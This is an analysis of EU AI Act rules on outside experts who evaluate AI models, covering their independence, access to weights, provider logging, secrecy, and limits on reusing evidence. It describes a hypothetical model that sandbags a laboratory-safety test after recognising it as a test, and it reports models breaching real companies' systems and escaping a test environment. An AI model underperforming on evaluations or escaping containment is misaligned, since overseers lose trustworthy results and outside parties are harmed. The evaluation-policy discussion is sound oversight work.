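Officials would want to know how much the company depends on B. If the €80,000 was a tenth of its yearly income and the work is finished, they could reasonably go ahead. If it was half, and B has talked about a second contract, the company has a reason to please B, which it might do with a damaging report on A. Officials should also ask who owns the test tasks. If the company still uses software or data belonging to B, the two share resources as well as a past contract.

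The problem would be worse if the Commission wanted the company to evaluate B's own model, since the company might have to contradict its earlier findings as well as a former client. A payment 14 months ago would be easier to accept, but the Commission could still take it into account, because 12 months is only a minimum. The Commission could also appoint the company with restrictions, such as having someone else do the scoring. The guidance for panel members expressly allows restrictions, and Article 3 does not prohibit them for evaluators.

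### Objections and dismissal

A provider that believes the chosen expert does not meet the criteria may submit "reasoned observations" under Article 3(5). Article 3 does not require the Commission to suspend the evaluation while it considers them, or to replace the expert. Providers may well know about ties that officials have missed, such as a job offer, but they also have an incentive to object to the experts most likely to find something wrong.

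The Commission may end an appointment if a material change in the expert's circumstances puts her independence in serious doubt, or if she fails to protect confidential information adequately. It may also end one if a provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. This standard is very high for a provider, which cannot demand the expert's contracts or bank records.

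These grounds are poorly suited to a conflict that existed from the start. If the company left B's payment out of its declaration, its circumstances have not changed since the appointment, so the ground about changes may not apply. A would then have to meet the high standard of proof. The Commission could probably end the contract over the false declaration instead. It would have good reason to, because A could challenge any decision that relied on tests by an expert who was never independent.

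Article 3(6)(c) also contains a wrong cross-reference. It refers to observations under paragraph 4, but that paragraph applies one of the Act's confidentiality rules to experts and does not provide for observations. The right to submit them is in paragraph 5, so a court would almost certainly read the reference as meaning paragraph 5.

A more serious omission is that Article 3 requires the Commission's own experts to stay independent only during their appointment. An evaluator could finish a report on a laboratory's model in March and join that laboratory in April. By contrast, Article 8(3)(c) requires the outside advisers who see confidential files on behalf of a provider facing a fine to tell the Commission if they go to work for that provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation. The Commission could try to prevent such moves in its experts' contracts, although a long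 ban might put good candidates off.

### Experts who examine AI systems

The implementing regulation's rules on experts do not apply to the experts and auditors who help examine AI systems under Article 75a(7). Article 1 of the regulation limits those rules to Article 92, and the Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions that concern only general-purpose models. Article 75a(7) requires these experts and auditors to be independent, but it sets no factors for the AI Office to weigh and gives the provider no specific right to comment on the choice.

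General EU law partly fills the gap. When the Commission pays an outside firm, the financial rules govern the contract and let the Commission reject a bidder whose other interests could harm the work. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also entitles companies to impartial treatment by EU institutions. A chatbot maker could rely on this if the AI Office based a decision on the findings of an auditor with close ties to a competitor. But it could probably do so only by challenging that decision in court, long after the auditor had seen its product and records. Staff borrowed from national authorities presumably remain subject to their own countries' conflict-of-interest rules.

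The AI Office could avoid much of this trouble by voluntarily applying the Article 3 factors. Otherwise, it could find an expert too close to the industry to evaluate a company's model but independent enough to examine the chatbot that runs on it, which would be hard to explain.

### The scientific panel

The scientific panel is the only large group of outside experts that the European Commission has finished selecting. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* limits it to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission appointed all 60 members in June 2026. Their experience includes frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing and industry, according to The Brussels Times.

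Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and a record of research on AI or its effects. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with one to three from each country if suitable candidates apply. Nationals of other countries could therefore fill at most 12 of the 60 seats, even though many people experienced in testing frontier models work in Britain and the United States.

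Members are paid only when they lead or contribute to a task requested by the AI Office. Most therefore need another employer, which makes the conflict rules more important. The regulation forbids members to work for a provider during their term, or to have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The wording of the 2025 call was stricter, excluding anyone who had any contract with a provider on or after the day they applied. Taken literally, that would exclude everyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, so officials presumably overlooked ordinary customer contracts.

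Declaring an interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. If officials find a conflict, they can refuse the appointment or exclude the member from particular meetings, drafting work or votes. The European Commission must also publish the members' CVs and declarations, so that journalists, researchers and providers can look for missing entries.

Excluding members for conflicts of interest could make it harder for the panel to use its most important power, the qualified alert, which needs the support of at least a simple majority of the members. If that means a majority of all 60, each exclusion has the same effect as a vote against. With ten members excluded, an alert would need 31 votes from the remaining 50.

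When the Commission picks a panel member to evaluate a model, it must also check whether the appointment could affect any task she is already doing for the panel and, if so, give that task to someone else. This protects the panel's work more than the evaluation. A member who had voted for an alert about a model might then test the same model to find out whether the alert was right. The provider could reasonably complain that she had already made up her mind, but her vote is not among the factors in Article 3(1).

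The panel had only begun its work by late November. It held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and then contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped models, including one about what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The members first met in person on 23 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they discussed the scope of their first projects, on evaluations and the five risk areas in the AI Office's tender. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

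### Scoring the evaluators whom providers hire

In 2026 the AI Office also worked on a scoring system for outside evaluators. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July and published a report on 21 October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the system would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. They should know the relevant field, have the skills to test models and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the idea but raised concerns and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office described the report as its current view, which may change.

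The proposal concerns evaluators whom providers engage to meet their own duties under the AI Act and the code of practice. The European Commission's invitation to the workshop excluded the requirements for panel members and for experts whom the Commission appoints. (For the appointed experts, it cited Article 92(3), which is about access to models, but clearly meant Article 92(2).) A high score would therefore not entitle an evaluator to work for the Commission.

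The same few organisations are likely to be candidates for both kinds of work, and the two sets of criteria could conflict. Evaluators gain experience with frontier models mainly by testing them, often under contract to the developers. Each new contract may improve an evaluator's score for qualifications, but it also adds a tie that the Commission must weigh if it later considers that evaluator for an evaluation of its own.

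### Former employees and shareholders

Many of the best-qualified people used to work for a frontier laboratory and may still own shares in it, which is a closer connection than a testing contract. Brundage and colleagues say that many frontier AI experts hold shares in these companies, and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. Former employees cannot always sell their shares, because several of the companies are still private and it may be hard to find a buyer quickly.

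One proposal for company-hired audits sets stricter rules for the lead auditor than for the rest of the team. The lead auditor would own no shares directly in the audited company and would disclose indirect interests, such as a stake in an investment fund that holds the shares. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. People moving between laboratories and auditing organisations, in either direction, would have to observe a waiting period. If a long wait would exclude too many specialists, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, and the auditors would publicly justify the exception.

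| | Scientific panel members | Article 92(2) experts | Lead auditors, as proposed by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past job or contract with a laboratory | Declared for the past five years, then weighed | Contracts weighed for at least the past 12 months | A waiting period of unspecified length |
| Shares in a laboratory | Declared above €10,000 or 5% of votes, then weighed | No specific rule, but covered by the declaration of interest | No direct shares in the company under audit |

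One objection is that a respectable lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who has a conflict of interest and does the real work. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. A signature makes the lead auditor answerable for the result, but she may still not know enough to notice when a subcontractor sets up a test in a way that makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

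The rule on shares also fails to cover holdings in competitors. A lead auditor with a large holding in laboratory B could examine laboratory A as long as she disclosed it, even though a bad report on A might raise the value of her shares. The AI Act is better on this point because it requires independence from every provider.

Stricter rules could also exclude experienced testers, which is one argument against them. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which internal records to ask for and how a developer might get better performance out of it, while an academic with no industry ties may have seen such models only through a public interface. An evaluation that misses a dangerous ability because the tester was inexperienced is no more useful than a biased one. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already test models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they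 know the shortage of experienced testers at first hand, but they also have an interest in rules that keep their colleagues eligible.

The Commission can probably set stricter independence rules than a private auditing profession could, because it needs only enough people for a few evaluations a year, while yearly audits of every frontier company would need many more. The shortage of independent experts also varies by subject. A virologist who can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work is unlikely to have been paid in an AI company's shares, so the Commission would lose few virologists by excluding shareholders. Much of the practical knowledge about loss of control is inside the companies, so for that subject the Commission may have to accept a former employee and have someone else make the final decisions about the tests.

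## What experts may see, test and disclose

In May 2026, the Commission could access the newest models only if companies offered. OpenAI volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced none. When journalists asked how the Commission would keep such access from becoming a security risk, a spokesperson said only that it would take the necessary precautions. Since August, the Commission has been able to order a provider to open its model to officials and appointed experts, and some rules now govern how those people must protect what they see.

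### The access decision

The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue", asking the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted to make this step compulsory because the answers might make deeper access unnecessary. The dialogue remains optional, so the Commission can order access without first giving the provider weeks to prepare.

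Under Article 92(4) of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, an access request must cover the same basic points as a request for information, such as its purpose and deadline, and must also give reasons. Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 adds that the decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and may set a minimum speed. Speed matters because a test that needs 10,000 attempts will take more than four days if the provider's interface accepts only 100 an hour. The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

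Neither text sets a minimum length for the evaluation itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that companies give outside evaluators from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An expert who finds on the fourth day that her software misreads the model's answers needs time to fix it and start again. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, therefore asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and that the Commission can extend. The final regulation leaves the length to be set in each decision.

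### Levels of access

Article 2(2) lists several kinds of access without defining them. The most sensitive is access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training that together hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The table gives a plausible reading of each item.

| Access | What the tester can do | What this can establish |
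|---|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Send inputs in bulk and collect the answers | What a user could get out of the model |
| Internal access | Use versions and tools that the company keeps in-house | What the model can do without its filters and refusals |
| Source code | Read the programs that train, run and filter the model | Whether a safeguard exists and when it operates |
| Weights | Train the model further on a few examples and trace its calculations | Whether an ability is absent or only suppressed |
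| Hosting infrastructure | Examine the servers and networks | Whether a thief could copy the model, and whether customers get the version under test |
| System state | Read and change values in memory while the model works | Whether the model has recognised a test, and whether that alters its answer |
| Employee-level access | Reach whatever staff can reach, such as internal test results | Whether the company knew of a problem it did not report |

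The list is open-ended, so evaluators' access can go beyond even what employees have. Uuk had asked the Commission to state that evaluators may test the model both with and without its safeguards. The final text does not say this, but the term "internal access" and the ban on constraints that impede evaluation give the Commission a good argument for demanding both versions.

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access to a model: black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (a limited view of the internals) and white-box (full access, including further training). They suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and that white-box access might suit a model that is far more capable than its predecessors or whose release depends on the evaluation's results. By this reasoning, the Commission will often have grounds to ask for more than black-box access, because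 an Article 92 evaluation can lead to a model's removal from the market.

### A test that the interface gets wrong

Suppose an expert wants to know whether a model could help an amateur with dangerous laboratory work. She gives it 100 multiple-choice questions about why a procedure failed, each with four possible answers. It gets 30 right, only slightly more than the 25 it would average by guessing, so she is inclined to report that it would be little use to someone planning a poisoning.

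The provider then shows her the reasoning that the model writes before each answer, which the ordinary interface hides. For 35 of the 70 wrong answers, the model had reached the correct option in its reasoning, written that the question looked like a safety test, and then chosen a different option. It could therefore have answered at least 65 questions correctly. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance "sandbagging".

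If the model had written nothing revealing, she would have needed to investigate further. With access to the weights, she could have trained it on a few correct answers from an unrelated subject and repeated the test. A jump in the score would have suggested that the model already had the knowledge, since a few physics answers cannot teach it biology. But training it on too many laboratory questions might have created the ability she was trying to detect.

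Testing a model through the interface can also make it look more dangerous than it is. If the 100 questions had leaked into its training data, it might repeat the answers without being able to solve a new problem. Training data is not on the list in Article 2, but the Commission could request it under the list's open wording or ask about it under Article 91.

Uuk cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 to support access to weights and infrastructure. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information important for interpreting the results. The case supports a narrower point, because by Uuk's account METR needed the model's internal reasoning to detect sandbagging, and a provider can display written reasoning through an interface. The better argument for access to weights is that a model may not write its reasoning down, or may write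 something that does not reflect how it reached the answer.

### Objections to deep access

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation in March 2026 and took comments for four weeks. Industry groups focused on the list of access levels. CCIA Europe, an association of computer, communications and internet companies, argued in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that an API should be the preferred method and that any access to a model should be a last resort. BSA wanted the Commission to delete source code, weights and employee-level access from the list.

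The Commission could hardly grant BSA's request on source code, because Parliament and the Council had already named source code in Article 92(3). BSA's objection to weight access is more serious, because a thief who copies the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and the provider cannot recall the copy. BSA cites a RAND study that counted 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. It also fears that governments with a weaker rule of law would follow the EU in demanding access.

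Developers can give evaluators access to a model's weights without handing over a copy. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators use some white-box tools in this way. Other safeguards include accounts that expire automatically, supervised rooms on the company's premises and a division of tasks so that no single evaluator sees everything. Secure enclaves, which process data in sealed-off hardware, are still awkward to use because all parties must be online at once. BSA accepts secure environments that leave the weights in the developer's custody, so the two sides are closer than its request for deletion suggests, and they disagree mainly about who controls the machine used for testing.

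BSA also objected to letting evaluators "modify" the system state, because this might alter a live service. Evaluators can avoid that by working on a separate copy of the running model. The final regulation keeps the power to modify but does not require a separate copy, so a careful access decision would require one.

The objection about infrastructure remains largely unanswered. Many providers rent servers from cloud companies, and anyone can run a model whose weights are public. A provider cannot give experts access to a data centre it does not control. Article 92 binds the provider and its representative, so the Commission probably could not use it against a separate cloud company.

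AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land (2026), complained that employee-level access varied from provider to provider. A company that lets all its engineers download the weights would have to give an expert more access than a company that lets only five people use them. The association proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The final text requires access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is looser but still gives providers a basis for contesting requests. For example, an expert checking whether a provider has published a proper summary of its training data would struggle to justify inspecting its servers.

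AI & Partners also objected that a provider could not contest the terms before complying with them. A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but the decision still applies while the case is pending unless the provider persuades the court to suspend it. A provider that refuses access in the meantime risks a fine.

### Turning off the provider's logs

If the expert tests a model on the provider's machines, the provider can normally record every question she asks. The provider could then learn which danger worries the Commission, train the next version to pass the same questions, or even adjust the model during the test. Article 2(3) therefore lets the Commission require the provider to disable logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported the power for this reason.

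CCIA Europe replied that barring providers from logging evaluators' activity conflicts with Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect them against cyber attack. Companies detect intruders partly by reading logs. BSA added that a provider without logs cannot verify that evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose, and proposed a logging protocol that both sides would agree on in advance.

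The Commission made only a small concession. The draft referred to an order to "disable and remove" logging measures, and the final text refers only to an order to disable them, so a provider probably need not dismantle its logging software. But a provider could often separate the two kinds of record, for example by logging that 40 gigabytes left a server at two in the morning but not what the expert asked the model. The expert could keep the full record herself and give it to the Commission. Article 2 does not require anyone to do so, which is a weakness if a test goes wrong and investigators need to reconstruct what the model did.

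### Access to AI systems

The rules for AI systems are much shorter. Article 75a(6), reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, allows the AI Office to order any "operator" to provide access and explanations and to retain data. The term includes importers and distributors as well as providers.

Article 75a(6) does not list levels of access. A chatbot maker might argue that access to its "system" means access to the product as customers use it, but the duty to explain weakens that argument. The company could hardly explain, for example, why the chatbot refuses a request in German but grants it in Polish without describing its filters. For high-risk systems, Article 74(13) allows access to source code only when it is necessary and other tests and checks have failed to settle the matter. For models, other checks need not come first, and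 Article 92(3) names source code among the possible means of access.

Article 75a doesn't grant a power over logging either. A company under both procedures could therefore receive one order to preserve its chatbot's records and another to stop recording an expert's tests of the underlying model. It could obey both, since the first protects evidence of the company's own conduct and the second keeps the Commission's questions secret.

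### Embedded evaluators

An Article 92 evaluation ends when the European Commission has its answer. The AI Office's November call on embedded evaluation concerns outside evaluators who would stay inside a company for longer, as some laboratories have promised to allow. The Commission asks what these evaluators should see, and suggests models used only internally, training data, records of internal use, monitoring systems and incident reports. It also mentions advance notice of new training methods, which would let evaluators prepare tests before the resulting model exists.

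The AI Office's call also asks about duration (continuous, fixed-term or periodic) and how to settle disputes when an evaluator wants to widen the assessment. It asks how to judge the record of evaluators whose best work is confidential, and whether an authority should grade them. Evaluators who spend a year among a company's engineers may come to see problems as the engineers do, so the call raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and setting waiting periods between jobs.

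The questions about publication go furthest beyond the existing rules. The AI Office asks whether embedded evaluators should be able to publish their terms of engagement, methods and findings, and to disclose what access the company refused them. It also asks on what grounds a company could delay or redact a report, and whether the report should indicate if the missing material affects its conclusions. An expert under Article 92(2) has no right to publish, because the Commission decides whether to publish anything.

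The call leaves open who would appoint embedded evaluators. It starts from the AI Office's draft criteria for evaluators that providers hire, which suggests officials are thinking at least partly of people the providers would choose and pay.

### When a test reaches the outside world

Testing a model's hacking skills can cause a real break-in. On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in another company's service during a test. Irregular, an independent company that runs cyber security evaluations, had mistakenly given the model internet access when setting up the test environment (The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and denied that the model had escaped from a closed environment.

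In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during testing in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular then said the breaches at Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were all part of one issue. OpenAI said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test systems connected to the internet while its models had been told they were in a simulation. The July attack on Hugging Face seems to be separate, because in that case OpenAI's models found their own way out of the test environment.

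Constantin reads the Irregular incidents more as a failure to manage a supplier than as evidence of what the models can do. That is a fair account of the cause, though a model still had to find and use a weakness in a real company's defences. The incidents also bear on CCIA Europe's objection, made in April, to having one expert evaluate several competing providers. Its main concerns were that trade secrets might leak and that uniform advice could increase security vulnerabilities. At Irregular, one faulty environment affected four customers. The AI Office could have the same problem if it sends every cyber evaluation to one contractor, and the pool of qualified contractors is small.

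A company that hires its own tester can choose the contractor, inspect the set-up and write safety terms into the contract. A provider can do none of this when the Commission appoints the expert, and the implementing regulation has no rules on containing a model during a test or paying for damage. General EU law offers a partial remedy. Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to compensate for damage that its institutions or servants cause in performing their duties, and an Article 92(2) expert acts on the Commission's behalf. But a hacked company would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, which is difficult without a rule on containment. It could also sue the contractor in a national court, where the contractor might blame its instructions.

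The provider could still be responsible if the test ran on its own servers behind its own firewall, because its duty to secure the model would still apply. It would have a much better defence if the Commission had ordered it to lift a restriction. The fairest rule is probably that whoever controls the network connection is responsible for it. The Commission could apply that rule through the "conditions" in its access decision, which could name who checks the connection before each run, who may stop the test and who keeps the log.

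Someone must also warn the victims of a breach. Irregular told the developers in late July about breaches that had happened in May, and the public learned of them in stages over the next seven weeks. An appointed expert has a duty of secrecy, so her contract should state whether, if she sees the model enter someone else's network, she may warn the owner herself or must wait for an official.

The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre plan to build a secure platform with simulated environments for such tests, and the Commission expects a separate capacity for evaluating advanced models' cyber abilities to be working in 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*). ITPro reports that the Capgemini consortium's work will include adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A shared platform would give the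 AI Office more control over safety than a contractor's private servers would, but a mistake in its design would affect every test run there.

### What an expert must keep secret

Article 78 of the AI Act protects business secrets, source code, inspections, public security and court proceedings. An expert could therefore breach it by revealing which models the European Commission is testing, even without revealing how they work. Recital 167 gives the purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

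Article 78(2), quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, sets out the more practical duties. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. CCIA Europe complained that the draft regulation disregarded Article 78(2). Article 3(4) of the final text applies it to Article 92(2) experts, with the necessary adaptations.

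It may be hard to decide when experts should delete the information they hold. CCIA Europe wanted them to delete everything when their contracts ended, but the provider may dispute the results a year later, and the Commission has up to five years from an infringement to impose a fine, or longer if its investigative steps interrupt that period. Article 3(2) also requires experts to keep sensitive information available to the Commission. The obvious solution is for experts to give the Commission their data and test records when they finish, and then delete their own copies.

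Experts must also comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the professional secrecy rule for EU officials. It forbids them to disclose confidential information, particularly about companies and their business relations, even after they leave their posts. For example, an expert who evaluates a model may not describe its architecture at a conference years later.

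Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether she has, or can use, proper information security protocols. An academic without a secure laboratory could presumably qualify by working on the Commission's systems. CCIA Europe had asked for a strict requirement, with the Commission verifying each expert's arrangements. The final text adds a duty to "assess" the protocols but does not explicitly bar a candidate whose protocols are weak. Once appointed, she must maintain appropriate protocols throughout her appointment.

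Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally pass on know-how, for example by suggesting to one laboratory a technique they first saw at another. Because no protocol can make experts forget what they have learned, limiting what each person sees protects sensitive information better than a promise of silence. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material only to part of an audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly.

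For AI systems, Article 75a(7) requires the AI Office to share information from experts' monitoring with the relevant national authorities. This helps an authority that supervises a company using the monitored chatbot, but it also means that more authorities must keep the information safe.

### How an accused provider sees the evidence

The implementing regulation does not prescribe a form for an expert's report or give the provider a right to correct a draft. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies correct drafts in audits they commission, so that a misread setting is not published as a finding. The AI Act guarantees the provider a chance to respond once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to answer in writing, up from 14 in the draft regulation. CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, and for up to two months in complex cases.

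The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file at this stage. Its own staff receive the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its named outside advisers may normally see the whole accessible file unredacted, electronically or at the Commission's premises.

Suppose the Commission accuses laboratory A of weak safeguards and relies partly on test results from laboratory B. A's outside expert can read B's results in full and check whether the comparison is fair. She may suspect that the two models had different tools, but A's engineers, who could confirm it, cannot see B's data. She has one week from receiving access to ask for a version without B's secrets that she can show them, or for permission to add another outside specialist. The Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases, when A cannot otherwise defend itself properly. If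 B refuses, the Commission decides.

Some material stays closed even to the outside advisers. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would probably harm its owner more than it would help the defence. Internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel and national authorities are also excluded. If the preliminary findings mention the expert's report, A must receive a copy. Otherwise, perhaps because the results favoured A, the Commission might call the report an internal document and withhold it. That would be hard to defend, because the Commission's 2005 notice on files in competition cases gives the accused company access to commissioned studies, along with their terms of reference and methods.

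CCIA Europe wanted the advisers to see only what they need to know, since the file may contain source code. It also wanted stronger rights of defence for accused providers. These requests are in tension because a company may be the accused in one case and the owner of the secrets in another.

Article 9 governs what counts as confidential once proceedings have opened. The Commission can require a company to mark its confidential passages, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If officials reject a claim, or see an overriding interest in disclosure, the company has one week to object. The Commission may then issue a reasoned decision, and must wait at least another week before disclosing the information. CCIA Europe said one week to object was too short for a case with many disputed documents, but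 the Commission kept that deadline.

### Requests from the public

A journalist or researcher can request the file under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents, which any EU citizen or resident can use. The implementing regulation does not mention public requests and gives the public no right to the file. The Commission must withhold anything whose release would undermine public security. It must also withhold anything whose release would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of investigations, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

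The Commission does not always have to examine each document covered by such a request. In *EnBW* (2014), a case about a cartel file, the Court of Justice let it presume that disclosure would harm those interests unless the requester proved otherwise. The Commission would probably claim the same presumption for files under the AI Act.

If a researcher asked for a report on a model's hacking abilities, the Commission might refuse the whole document, or release the general conclusions and withhold the tasks. The Commission would have good reason to withhold the tasks, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models on the test. It is harder to justify concealing that an evaluation took place and what it broadly found. Uuk asked the Commission to publish a redacted summary of every completed evaluation, so that Parliament, journalists and civil society could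 judge how well it was supervising the companies. The final regulation does not require this, but the Commission may still publish summaries that respect Article 78.

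## The limit on using collected information

An expert who tests a chatbot for one kind of breach will sometimes find evidence of another. Article 75a(8) of the AI Act limits how the AI Office may use that evidence. In the official text on EUR-Lex, information "collected pursuant to this Article" may be "used only for the purpose of this Regulation". The EU courts have not yet interpreted this sentence, which has applied only since July 2026, but they have interpreted similar clauses in competition law since the 1980s.

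### The wording of Article 75a(8)

In February 2026, Spain asked that the AI Office share the results of experts' investigations with national authorities, according to the government comments collected by the Council of the EU. The Council took up the idea. The limit on use seems to have first appeared in the draft agreement of May, which *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets beside the institutions' earlier versions. The negotiators therefore added the limit to a text that already required sharing, and presumably thought the two could work together.

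The May draft covered information collected "pursuant to this provision", which might have meant only what experts gather. The final text says "pursuant to this Article", which covers everything the AI Office collects under Article 75a. That includes answers to information requests, copies made during inspections and the results of testing a system that the office has ordered a company to open. Voluntary answers to simple requests are also included, because Article 75a(3) provides for them.

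A court would probably treat an expert's test scores as collected information, even if the AI Office argued that the expert produced them rather than collected them. The scores come from access that the company had to give, and they may reveal more than any document.

Some information reaches the AI Office in other ways. Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents under Article 75(1a), members of the public complain under Article 85, and a company may show officials internal documents during the structured dialogue in Article 75c(3). Read literally, Article 75a(8) covers none of this information. On that reading, a company that volunteers a damaging safety report during the dialogue would have less protection than one that waits for a formal demand. The company could avoid this by asking the AI Office to send a simple request for the report first.

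The AI Office cannot avoid the limit by claiming that it used its general market surveillance powers instead. Recital 33 of the amending law, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, rules out using a general power to get around the limits on a specific one.

Because the phrase "used only" does not specify a user, the limit seems to apply to the information itself and to bind anyone who receives it under the Act, including outside experts and national authorities.

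The phrase "for the purpose of this Regulation" is harder to interpret. The AI Act's purposes include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. If any use that served those purposes were allowed, the AI Office could freely pass test records to privacy, consumer and equality regulators, and the word "only" would exclude very little.

Recital 32 supports reading the purpose more narrowly, as applying and enforcing the AI Act. It deals with AI systems inside very large online platforms, which fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Both laws protect fundamental rights, so this rule makes sense only if a shared aim is not enough to permit that use.

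Recitals are not binding on their own, and Article 75a(8) contains no exception for consent. But the limit mainly protects companies, so a court would probably let a company waive it. A platform might do so to avoid answering the same questions twice.

### Information about models

Article 75a(8) does not cover information the European Commission collects about general-purpose AI models under Articles 91 and 92. Neither article has a matching clause, and the Commission's implementing regulation does not add one in its rules on access and experts.

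Other rules partly fill the gap. Requests must state their purpose and authorities must delete data they no longer need, but neither rule expressly forbids using the data for another purpose in the meantime. Recital 32 refers to information obtained under the AI Act as a whole, so it gives model providers some protection against reuse under the Digital Services Act.

The Commission could argue that the legislators knew how to write a limit and chose not to include one for models. The argument is weak because the articles on models date from 2024 and the 2026 amendments left these two unchanged. A provider could reply that the EU's general principles on the rights of defence apply whether or not a given law repeats them. The Court of Justice relied on those principles in its competition cases, though it also had an express clause to interpret.

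The legal basis of a request can therefore change how well the same record is protected. If a company hands over logs of its hacking tests under Article 75a, the Commission may not use them to prove a competition offence, but under Article 91 the company has to rely on general principles for that protection. A company subject to both procedures has good reason to mark each document with the request it was supplied under.

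The AI Office may use records from a chatbot inquiry to show that the company broke the AI Act's rules on models, because those rules are part of the same Regulation. It may also use records from an inquiry into a model to show that the company broke the Act's rules on AI systems.

### A provider's own advisers

When a provider facing a fine over its model sees the Commission's file, the provider and its outside advisers may use the documents only in that case and in related court or administrative proceedings about the AI Act, under Article 8(10) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755.

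An adviser can therefore cite a competitor's test results when she asks the General Court to annul her client's fine. She cannot use them to sue the competitor for patent infringement, even if they show that it copied her client's method, or attach them to a complaint to a competition authority. The rule also covers the redacted documents that the provider's own staff receive. An adviser who has to report a new job with her client or a competitor must also assure the Commission that she will keep to the limit.

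This limit is stricter than Article 75a(8), which is reasonable because the Commission has to enforce the whole Act, while an adviser needs the documents only to defend one client. But Article 8 sets no penalty for an adviser who breaks the rule. The Commission would have to rely on the terms of disclosure she signed and, if she is a lawyer, on her professional body.

Article 8(10) applies only to cases about models. For AI systems, the text published by the Future of Life Institute provides for access to the file through "negotiated disclosure" and lets the Commission adopt more detailed rules later. Without such rules, any limit on a chatbot maker's advisers must come from the negotiated terms.

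### Similar clauses in competition and platform law

EU competition law has stricter limits than the newer laws on platforms and AI.

| Law | Information covered | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 17, the competition rules from 1962 to 2004, Article 20(1) | Requests, sector inquiries and inspections | The relevant request or investigation |
| Regulation 1/2003, the present competition rules, Article 28(1) | Requests, interviews, sector inquiries and inspections | The purpose for which the authority acquired it |
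| Digital Markets Act, Article 36 | Everything collected under the Act | The purposes of the Act, with two additions |
| Digital Services Act, Article 79(5) | Requests, interviews and inspections | The purpose of the Act |
| AI Act, Article 75a(8) | Everything collected under Article 75a | The purpose of the Act |
| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, Article 8(10) | Documents from the Commission's file | The proceedings concerned, and related ones under the AI Act |

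Under Regulation 1/2003, information may be used only for the subject of the inquiry in which it was collected. If inspectors looking for a cement cartel copy a letter about an unrelated glass cartel, they cannot use that copy to prove the glass cartel, although the same law prohibits both. Article 12 allows the Commission and national competition authorities to exchange evidence, but the same limit applies to the recipient. The AI Act, as worded, allows the AI Office to use evidence of a second breach of the Act.

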